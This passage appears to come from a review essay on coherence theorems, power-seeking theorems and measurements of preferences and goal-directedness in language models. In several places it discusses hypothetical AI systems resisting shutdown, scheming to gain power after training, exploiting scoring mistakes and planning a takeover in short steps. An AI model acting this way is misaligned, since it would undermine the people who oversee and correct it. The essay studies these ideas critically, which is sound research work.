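- Independence requires that if $X\succ Y$, then $pX+(1-p)Z\succ pY+(1-p)Z$ for any $Z$ and any probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which is better.
- Continuity requires that if $X\succ Y\succ Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$ and some other mixture of them is worse.

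An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$X\succeq Y\iff\sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o)\ \ge\ \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

To construct $u$, we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a holiday and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the holiday has a utility of 0.7. Continuity ensures that every outcome has such a probability. By independence, we can then replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent, which reduces the whole to a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The probability of the best outcome in that single lottery is the original lottery's expected utility.

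The theorem is not about exploitation. To show that an agent can be exploited, philosophers use money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10 cents for each improvement. It starts with tea and pays to swap it for juice, then the juice for coffee, then the coffee for tea. It now has its tea back but is 30 cents poorer, and a trader who repeats this a thousand times will make \$300. The agent loses money because its preferences violate transitivity, and the argument for AI risk requires a similar penalty for violating each of the other axioms.

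### Incomplete preferences

Thornley argues that violating completeness carries no such penalty. This axiom has long had critics. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, a 2023 decision theory paper, the economist Robert Aumann considered it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may not prefer either. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. They can still pick one arbitrarily, so always having to choose something does not show that an agent's preferences are complete.

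Someone with this gap may seem easy to exploit. Suppose they can take the egg and \$10 now, or move on to a choice between the egg alone and the album. They might move on, since they don't prefer the egg and \$10 to the album. They might then choose the egg, since they don't prefer the album to it, and end up \$10 worse off than if they had taken the first offer.

Thornley proposes a rule that agents never choose an option they like strictly less than one they have already turned down. An agent that has turned down the egg and \$10 will then take the album. The rule never requires agents to act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can foresee their own later choices. Suppose an agent has turned down $A$, and the rule forbids $B$ because it is worse than $A$, so the agent must take $C$ even though it prefers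 $B$. By transitivity, $C$ is also worse than $A$. But an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than $A$ would have taken $A$ earlier.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. If so, the \$10 the agent passed up is irrelevant. But this principle concerns what rationality requires, while the argument for AI risk depends on a prediction about what machines will do, and a machine can easily take its past choices into account. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness. The philosopher Adam Bales likewise rejects the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility, for somewhat different reasons.

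One critic of Thornley's post objected that there obviously are coherence theorems, if the term covers any proof that agents who follow certain principles have a certain property. That is true, but the premise about dominated strategies is still unproved. The critic also asked for an example of a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem foolish. The request is fair, because a rule that avoids exploitation could still make a system less useful.

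Nate Soares gives a more substantial reply. John Wentworth had suggested viewing an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximizers, each of which can veto a trade. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth reports Soares's argument that the members would make contracts with one another that would complete the committee's preferences. Suppose a committee of two, Ann and Bob, will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One is worth 3 to Ann and −1 to Bob, and the other is worth −1 to Ann and 3 to Bob. Without a contract, one of them will veto whichever offer arrives. If they agree in advance to accept either, each expects to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The committee will then behave as if it were maximizing the sum of their utilities.

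But whether the committee should want this contract depends on another disputed axiom, Negative Dominance, which permits an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Under the contract, one member always ends up with −1, so the committee does not prefer either result to having no deal. The axiom therefore rules out preferring the contract to no deal. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that this axiom conflicts with Independence if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options.

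Soares's argument therefore works for agents that value lotteries by averaging, but it does not show that every capable agent must do so. The members also need some way to foresee offers and to bind their future selves, and nothing guarantees that training will provide one. Still, the argument shows that incomplete preferences have a real drawback. Thornley has since proposed using such preferences to design AI systems that do not resist shutdown.

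### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if advanced AI does act as if it maximizes expected utility, this may tell us very little. As Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), pointed out, any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the system would take action }a\text{ after }h\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

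The system then scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour scores as well. In a world without chance, we can get the same effect by assigning 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to all others. For example, a broken robot whose arm jerks left or right three times has eight possible histories. If the arm goes left, right, left, we assign 1 to that history, which makes the robot a perfect utility maximizer. We could do the same for any of the other seven, so the theorem rules out none of them. It also doesn't imply that the robot will guard its power supply so that its arm can keep moving.

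Shah argued only that we cannot infer from a system's intelligence that it will pursue goals. People might well build systems that do, but Shah treated that as a separate question and did not conclude that AI is safe.

Many people consider this construction a trick. Reinforcement learning scores results, so a system that went round in circles would do badly, even if we could later invent a utility function that fit its behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that a system that already cares about outcomes, but does so inconsistently, loses some of what it wants and so has a reason to become more consistent.

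These replies are reasonable, but they assume that the system cares about outcomes, which the theorem does not establish. One commenter gives the example of a classroom stock market where pupils enjoy pushing prices to funny numbers more than ending the term with pretend money. Anyone can take that money from them, but they lose nothing they value. The assumption is more plausible than it was in 2018, because developers now train models heavily on the results of long tasks. But this evidence comes from training, not from the theorem, and reward is not necessarily a network's goal.

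### Counting reward functions

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, so it would apply even to an agent whose goal we do not know. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave this idea its best-known mathematical form.

Turner and colleagues studied Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states and actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep a range of options available to the agent.

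"Most" has a precise meaning here. Take any reward function and list every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off, which is permanent, or enter a corridor from which it can reach the kitchen or the garden and stay there. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so just three states matter. If their rewards are 5, 2 and 0, there are six possible arrangements:

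| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | Switch off |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | Corridor |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | Corridor |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Corridor |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Corridor |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six arrangements. If the corridor led to 99 rooms, each with a different reward, staying on would be optimal in 99% of arrangements. In general, the theorem guarantees only that an option from the larger set is optimal in at least as many arrangements as an option from the smaller set.

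Turner and colleagues also define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, $V_R^*$ is the most reward it can expect from there under the reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is how much it values reward at each step compared with the step before. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and averages over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the robot that has switched itself off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The robot in the corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

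In Pac-Man, a player about to be caught by a ghost can reach thousands of lasting situations by moving away from the ghost, but only one "game over" screen by moving towards it. Most reward functions therefore favour moving away, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues inferred that agents which maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

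The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. The tendency to avoid shutdown also depends on the agent looking far ahead. If the robot cared only about its very next state, and the rewards for all states came from the same distribution, switching off and entering the corridor would be equally likely to be best. The paper also describes an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. It doesn't establish when a policy that gains power will take it from others.

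In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They needed only a decision procedure that picks different outcomes when someone changes its target in the right way. In the table, a robot that always aims for the second-best of the three outcomes enters the corridor in four of the six cases, and so does one that aims for the worst. The tendency therefore depends on giving all the arrangements equal weight, not on making excellent decisions.

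### Power without knowing the goal

Several philosophers have asked how much of this applies to real agents. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are useful for most goals, but does not count power among them. Gallow also warns that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. David Thorstad argues that the theorems from reinforcement learning do not show what their supporters think they show, and that they give little reason to fear catastrophe.

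Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes these criticisms seriously but tries to save what is right in the idea. The earlier theorems rely on strong assumptions about the agent's environment and on the assumption that the agent adds up rewards over time. Tarsney instead considers any finite decision tree that ends in one of at least three outcomes. An agent's position in the tree determines which lotteries over outcomes it can bring about, and a more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries.

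The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is random. The random draw treats all outcomes alike, leaves every kind of utility function possible, and has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. Tarsney then proves how such an agent will choose between two positions under four definitions of "more powerful":

| What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
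|---|---|
| All the lotteries the other position offers, and more | Greater than 50% |
| Room to improve in every direction on everything the other position offers | 100% |
| More than the other position offers, but only after we relabel the outcomes | At least 50% |
| Room to improve in every direction on the other position, but only after we relabel the outcomes | Greater than 50% |

Survival roughly fits the definition at the top of the table. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, while a surviving one can get nearly the same lottery by doing nothing and usually has other options. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so these definitions often cannot rank them.

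Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will prefer. Take four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In another, it can raise the probability of any outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. The better position depends on what the agent is like:

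| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good outcome. We cannot say which position a random agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

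The predictions become much stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any expected utility maximizer, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But in a world with many strong competitors, where seizing power is risky and means giving up other good things, we can predict little from the theorems about what an agent will do. Power also need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings.

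These results assume that agents maximize expected utility, and Tarsney doubts that the threat of exploitation will force advanced AI to do so. The paper also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. It makes a good case that power is useful to many possible agents, but to estimate the risk we also need to know which agents training produces.

### From possible goals to trained networks

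Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made this point in 2024 against what they called counting arguments. According to one such argument, training will probably produce a schemer, meaning a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later, because far more goals would lead a system to scheme than to be honestly helpful. Pope and Belrose replied that similar reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything general.

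To see why, suppose a network must answer yes or no to inputs made of ten yes-or-no features. There are 1,024 possible inputs, and developers train it on 900 of them. That leaves $2^{124}$, or about $2\times10^{37}$, rules that fit all the training data but differ on the other 124 inputs. Nearly all of these rules do about as well as guessing on the new inputs, but trained networks often do much better, because training favours some rules over others. Anyone counting goals must likewise weight each one by how likely training is to produce it. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others.

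This is a strong objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but it does not show that training will produce the goals developers want. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment organization Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that DeepMind's Sparrow model avoided racist statements when answering factual questions, but readily wrote racist poems after the team also trained it to write poetry.

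Turner has also come to criticize how people use power-seeking arguments, and he blames some of the confusion on loaded terms. A theorem that "optimal policies tend to seek power" can sound like a discovery about trained networks that pursue reward. In his view, such language drew researchers towards problems that networks may not have, such as how to stop a single-minded maximizer from taking control of its reward signal.

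There is some evidence that the theory misled people. Thornley lists more than a dozen papers and posts that make or repeat the claim about coherence theorems, including Shah's own post. The assumption that utility functions describe preferences well has also influenced practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds it in the standard methods of training language models on human feedback. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that these methods make people choose between two answers they consider incomparable. But it traces this habit to a long tradition in statistics and machine learning, so agent foundations is probably not to blame. We also can't tell from a mistaken premise in a dozen texts how much research went to the wrong problems.

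Responding to critics of their own AI work, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more broadly that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports the claim in its title with vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint has some force against arguments that infer danger from coherence alone, but there are other arguments for AI risk.

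Irving said on 80,000 Hours that instrumental convergence is, in a sense, "just planning". Planning means finding intermediate goals that help with a longer-term one, then working on them while correcting errors. Developers are working hard to train models to do this. Irving's argument doesn't depend on a utility function or a count of possible goals. He is unsure whether a model would choose to cause a disaster, but he sees no natural point at which small-scale cheating would stop as models become more capable.

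His interviewer raised Shah's argument that training models on tasks that last a week or a month should not teach them to take over the world, because a takeover would take longer. Irving replied that a long plan can consist of short steps. A model might draft a rough plan in a week and carry it out over several years, with no step taking more than a week, so a model trained on short tasks could have the skills for a long campaign.

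This is a better argument than one from coherence theorems because it starts from an ability that developers are deliberately creating. But it does not establish how much power a planner will seek. An agent that books a flight needs a password and a payment card, but has little reason to control the airline. A dangerous plan also requires a goal that justifies the effort and risk, or a poor understanding of where to stop.

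In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue that a network may learn during training to exploit mistakes in how people score its work, and to pursue broad goals by seeking power. Either claim could be wrong, but neither requires the network to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and researchers can look for such goals in existing models.

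## Measuring preferences and goals in language models

Researchers looking for goals in a language model have to decide whether to look for them in the network or in a character it plays. Some people regard the network as a simulator that can play many characters, because in pretraining it learned to continue text by many kinds of writer. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the "persona selection model", which treats the helpful assistant that developers train as a privileged character rather than one passing role among many. But the assistant behaves differently in different conversations, and a user who gets around its safety training can make it act as if it had suddenly acquired a new character.

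It could also be the program that runs the network. In the language-model agents that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes, this program records beliefs, desires and plans in files, in ordinary language. In a simulated town called Smallville, each agent had a written backstory that gave its occupation, relationships and goals. Editing that text changes the agent's goal without changing the network's parameters.

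"Its goal" can therefore mean a tendency that the network shows whatever character it plays, a value of the assistant, or a sentence in a file. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to protect privacy. This aim can affect a decision only if the text that the model is processing at that moment includes something about privacy. If the program has stored the instruction but not loaded it, the goal exists in a file but does not affect what the network does.

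Most of the measurements below come from giving a trained assistant a short prompt, so they may not apply to a program that works on a task for days.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

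A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a random number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Pr(\text{choose }x)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the two means, scaled by how much the utilities vary, and $\Phi$ uses the normal distribution to turn $z$ into a probability. If $x$ has a mean of 1, $y$ has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

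Larger models' choices fitted this formula better, and the value they placed on a lottery was closer to its expected utility. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle of the kind that makes an agent vulnerable to a money pump. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

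The fit has held up on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.1. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

But a utility function can fit a model's answers well even when those answers depend on how the tester asks the question. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answers "A" would be recorded as indifferent. Combining the answers averages out the effect of order, but the fitted utility then describes an average over prompts and may not predict the answer to any particular prompt.

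Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the options themselves. They took 100 of the original statements and had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder from weakest to strongest. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model that prefers a statement to some alternative should choose a stronger version over that alternative at least as often. If it chooses step 4 half the time but step 5 only 48% of the time, it fails the test for that ladder and that alternative.

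On average, across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never fell. The table gives the share for models tested both with and without extended reasoning, as published in June 2026:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
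| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning usually helped, but the full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini in both modes, which counts against the claim that coherence rises steadily with scale. The models could tell which statements were stronger. When they had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they chose the stronger one about 97% of the time.

The test counts a single small dip in a curve as a failure, but a model that rejects every version of a statement, however strong, passes with seven zeros. Opus 4.6's average curve was nearly flat, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the strength of the statements. Most curves did rise overall, and the best-fitting curve that never falls accounted for about 93% of the variation, so the results suggest a rough, noisy utility function.

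Ajayi and colleagues doubt that noise explains all the failures, because the failure rate varied by subject. Models with reasoning kept the right order in 89% of sequences about life and species, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. However, noise has the most effect when a model's preference between two options is weak, which may happen more often with contested subjects.

Asking for numbers is another way to look for a utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for different items. If a model answers \$30 for one item and \$20 for another, it should also say that the person would pay \$10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' answers were inconsistent enough that Ford and colleagues doubted any single utility function could faithfully summarize them. The models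 were judging someone else's preferences, though, so this is only indirect evidence about their own.

### Whether measured preferences guide behaviour

An expected utility maximizer would work harder for an outcome it values more, provided that it believed its work could help bring the outcome about and wasn't already working as hard as it could. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do this, using essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told each model that it was in a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own fitted ranking. Three other language models then judged the work without seeing the offer.

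Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have tried harder, because work done after an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. What the prize would fund did affect their work. When it would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

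The models may still have preferences despite this result. They may have treated the offers as fiction, and a translator who works equally well for every client may still care which client succeeds. But a utility function is useful mainly because it predicts what an agent will do, and in this experiment the fitted utilities did not predict how well the models did the work.

### Formal measures of goal-directedness

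The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a formula. For a system that acts in a series of states, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

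Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $a_t$ is its action in state $s_t$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions available. $\pi_\beta$ is how an imperfect maximizer of the utility function $U$ would behave. The maximizer acts at random if $\beta$ is zero, chooses better as $\beta$ rises, and aims for the worst outcome if $\beta$ is negative. The score measures how much better the most accurate $\pi_\beta$ predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

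Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives its moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because the cheese's location predicts both mice's moves equally well.

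The score depends on which outcomes the tester considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, just as Shah's broken robot perfectly maximizes a utility function made to fit it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very insightful. The tester has to propose a goal in the outside world and be able to try out different behaviours there. MacDermott and colleagues did this only in a small grid world with a cliff.

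A low score can also mean that a system is trying but lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, corrected for this by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used its full ability:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

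In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate instrument as often as it liked. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task, and used the result to simulate how tall a tower it should be able to build. If random choice gives 15 cm on average, using its full ability would give 18 cm and the model builds 17 cm, it scores two thirds because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice.

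They tested eight models in March and April 2025. None clearly reached full goal-directedness on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards something else. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Encouragement in the prompt helped but did not close the gap.

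The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. But it covers only the goal in the prompt, so if developers had trained a model to finish quickly, a low score might reflect that competing aim rather than a lack of goals. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies, so the results are a poor guide to current agents.

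Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. An ideal agent that cared only about reaching the goal would not take extra steps to fetch a useless key.

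They also recovered a rough map from the network's internal activity, showing the model's estimates of its own location and the goal's. Its moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence can help distinguish an agent with an unexpected goal from one that has the intended goal but is mistaken about where things are.

### Random errors and irrational ones

As discussed earlier, Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more random as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. They also tested whether a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it steadily. They trained networks of several sizes to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that repeatedly steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In larger networks, systematic error shrank much faster than random error, which means that these networks learned the right objective sooner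 than they learned to pursue it steadily.

Averaging several attempts reduces random error. For example, if squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.06, randomness accounts for 60% of the error. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.006, which lowers randomness's share of the error to 13%. But averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file.

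The tasks in this study had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think the training objectives were seriously wrong. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve. The study therefore gives little reassurance about the proxy problem.

Two other papers from 2026 try to measure irrationality directly. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the loss from an action $a$ in state $s$ as

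$$\mathcal{L}(a,s)=Q^*(s,a^\circ)-Q^*(s,a)$$

where $Q^*$ is the true long-run value of an action and $a^\circ$ is the best action. They prove limits on how far the total loss in deployment can differ from the loss in training. One part of this difference comes from changes in the environment, and the other from how well the agent generalizes. Their experiments used two small games, a taxi and a walk along a cliff. Outside such simple settings, the true values are usually unknown.

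*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) applies a similar measure to language models. For mathematics and programming, Qian and He assume that a rational reasoner always gets the right answer, so the measure is the error rate. GPT-5.5 scored 0.431 on problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, which means 43.1% of its answers were wrong. Calling this irrationality is misleading, because someone who cannot solve a problem is not necessarily irrational. Everitt and colleagues' formula is better in this respect because it compares a model's performance with its own ability.

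### A network as a pool of subagents

These measures look for one set of preferences, but a network might contain several. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, a choice that matches the loss used in pretraining. The network's output combines the subagents:

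$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^n P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability that subagent $i$ gives to outcome $o$, the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome that any influential subagent considers very unlikely gets a low probability in the pool.

Every subagent can gain from pooling if there are at least three outcomes. Suppose one subagent gives 69.9% to a compromise, 30% to its own favourite alternative and 0.1% to its rival's. The rival gives the compromise the same probability but swaps the other two. With equal weights, the pool gives the compromise about 95%, and each subagent's average utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53. With only two outcomes, subagents that disagree cannot all gain, because the pool falls between their positions and at least one loses. They also cannot all gain if the pool simply averages their probabilities,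 which amounts to picking one subagent at random to decide.

Lee and colleagues use the model to analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which bringing out a benevolent persona, "Luigi", also brings out an antagonistic one. The formula suggests this could happen because, if one subagent becomes more benevolent while the network's overall output stays fixed, the others must together shift in the opposite direction. They prove that, for small changes, deliberately bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent persona alone.

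This theorem is about a mathematical model, and it is hard to know whether it applies to a real network because the subagents are not unique. We can take almost any distribution as one subagent and calculate a second that, when pooled with the first, gives exactly the network's output. Researchers would need separate evidence, such as internal features they can change one at a time, to show that a particular set of subagents is real.

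### What a high or low score would mean

A high coherence score shows that one ranking summarizes a model's answers. The theory of ideal agents describes the model only if the same ranking also predicts its actions in new situations. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is the most direct test of this so far, and its result was negative. A high goal-directedness score would be better evidence, because it concerns effects on the world. But a model can get one by competently following instructions, without having any goal that persists when the instructions change, and many arguments about AI risk concern persistent goals.

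Low scores count against the claim that the theory describes today's networks, but they are weaker evidence about more capable ones. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and the results conflict on whether coherence rises with scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that it did, while Ajayi and colleagues found no steady rise.

Researchers also can't infer from a network's low score how well the theory fits the program that runs it. In Qian and He's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B got 45.1% of a set of mathematics problems wrong when the answer came from a vote among two attempts, and 21.2% wrong when the vote was among 32. A program that samples, checks and votes may behave much more like an ideal agent than the network inside it, so researchers also need to measure whole programs on long tasks.

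## Bridges from learning theory to trained networks

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's choices with a theory of choice. Other researchers use the mathematics of learning and prediction to work out what training should produce inside a network or what a capable agent must know. Experiments on real networks can check many of their claims. But a system can know a lot about the world without having goals of its own, so these results may show what a network knows but not what it will pursue.

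### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Neural networks are models of this kind, unlike a straight line fitted to data, where each combination of slope and height gives a different line. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give a minimal example with two parameters and a loss of $(u+v)^2$, which stays the same if we raise $u$ and lower $v$ by the same amount.

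Consider all the parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. In this example they form a long strip, with an area proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If the loss were $u^2+v^2$, they would form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$. In general, leaving out a slowly changing logarithmic factor, the volume of this region is

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. If we demand a loss 100 times smaller, the disc shrinks to a hundredth of its area, but the strip shrinks only to a tenth.

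*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that $\lambda$ equals $d/2$ when the data determine all $d$ parameters of a model, but $\lambda$ can be much lower in a neural network. A direction in which the loss rises slowly, as the fourth power of the distance, adds 1/4 to $\lambda$ instead of 1/2, and a direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing. We can therefore read $\lambda$ as a measure of effective complexity, roughly half the number of parameters that the data constrain.

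Watanabe used $\lambda$ to predict which solution a learner will prefer. To a good approximation, the free energy of a solution is

$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the solution's average loss on them. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every parameter setting and updates these probabilities on the data. It ends up giving most of its probability to the neighbourhood of the solution with the lowest free energy.

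Suppose there are two solutions. A simple one has a loss of 0.30 and a $\lambda$ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.25 and a $\lambda$ of 20:

| Training examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 334.5 | 388.2 | Simple |
| 2,000 | 638.0 | 652.0 | Simple |
| 3,000 | 940.0 | 910.1 | Complex |
| 10,000 | 3,046.1 | 2,684.2 | Complex |

The preference switches abruptly, at about 2,325 examples, because the odds between two solutions grow exponentially with the difference in free energy. The learner favours the simple solution by about a million to one at 2,000 examples and the complex one by about ten trillion to one at 3,000.

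If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower $\lambda$ is selected, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. In the red-door problem, SLT could therefore in principle predict whether a learner will end up seeking doors or red things. But a low $\lambda$ means only that many nearby parameter settings produce the behaviour, and the unintended goal might well be the simpler one.

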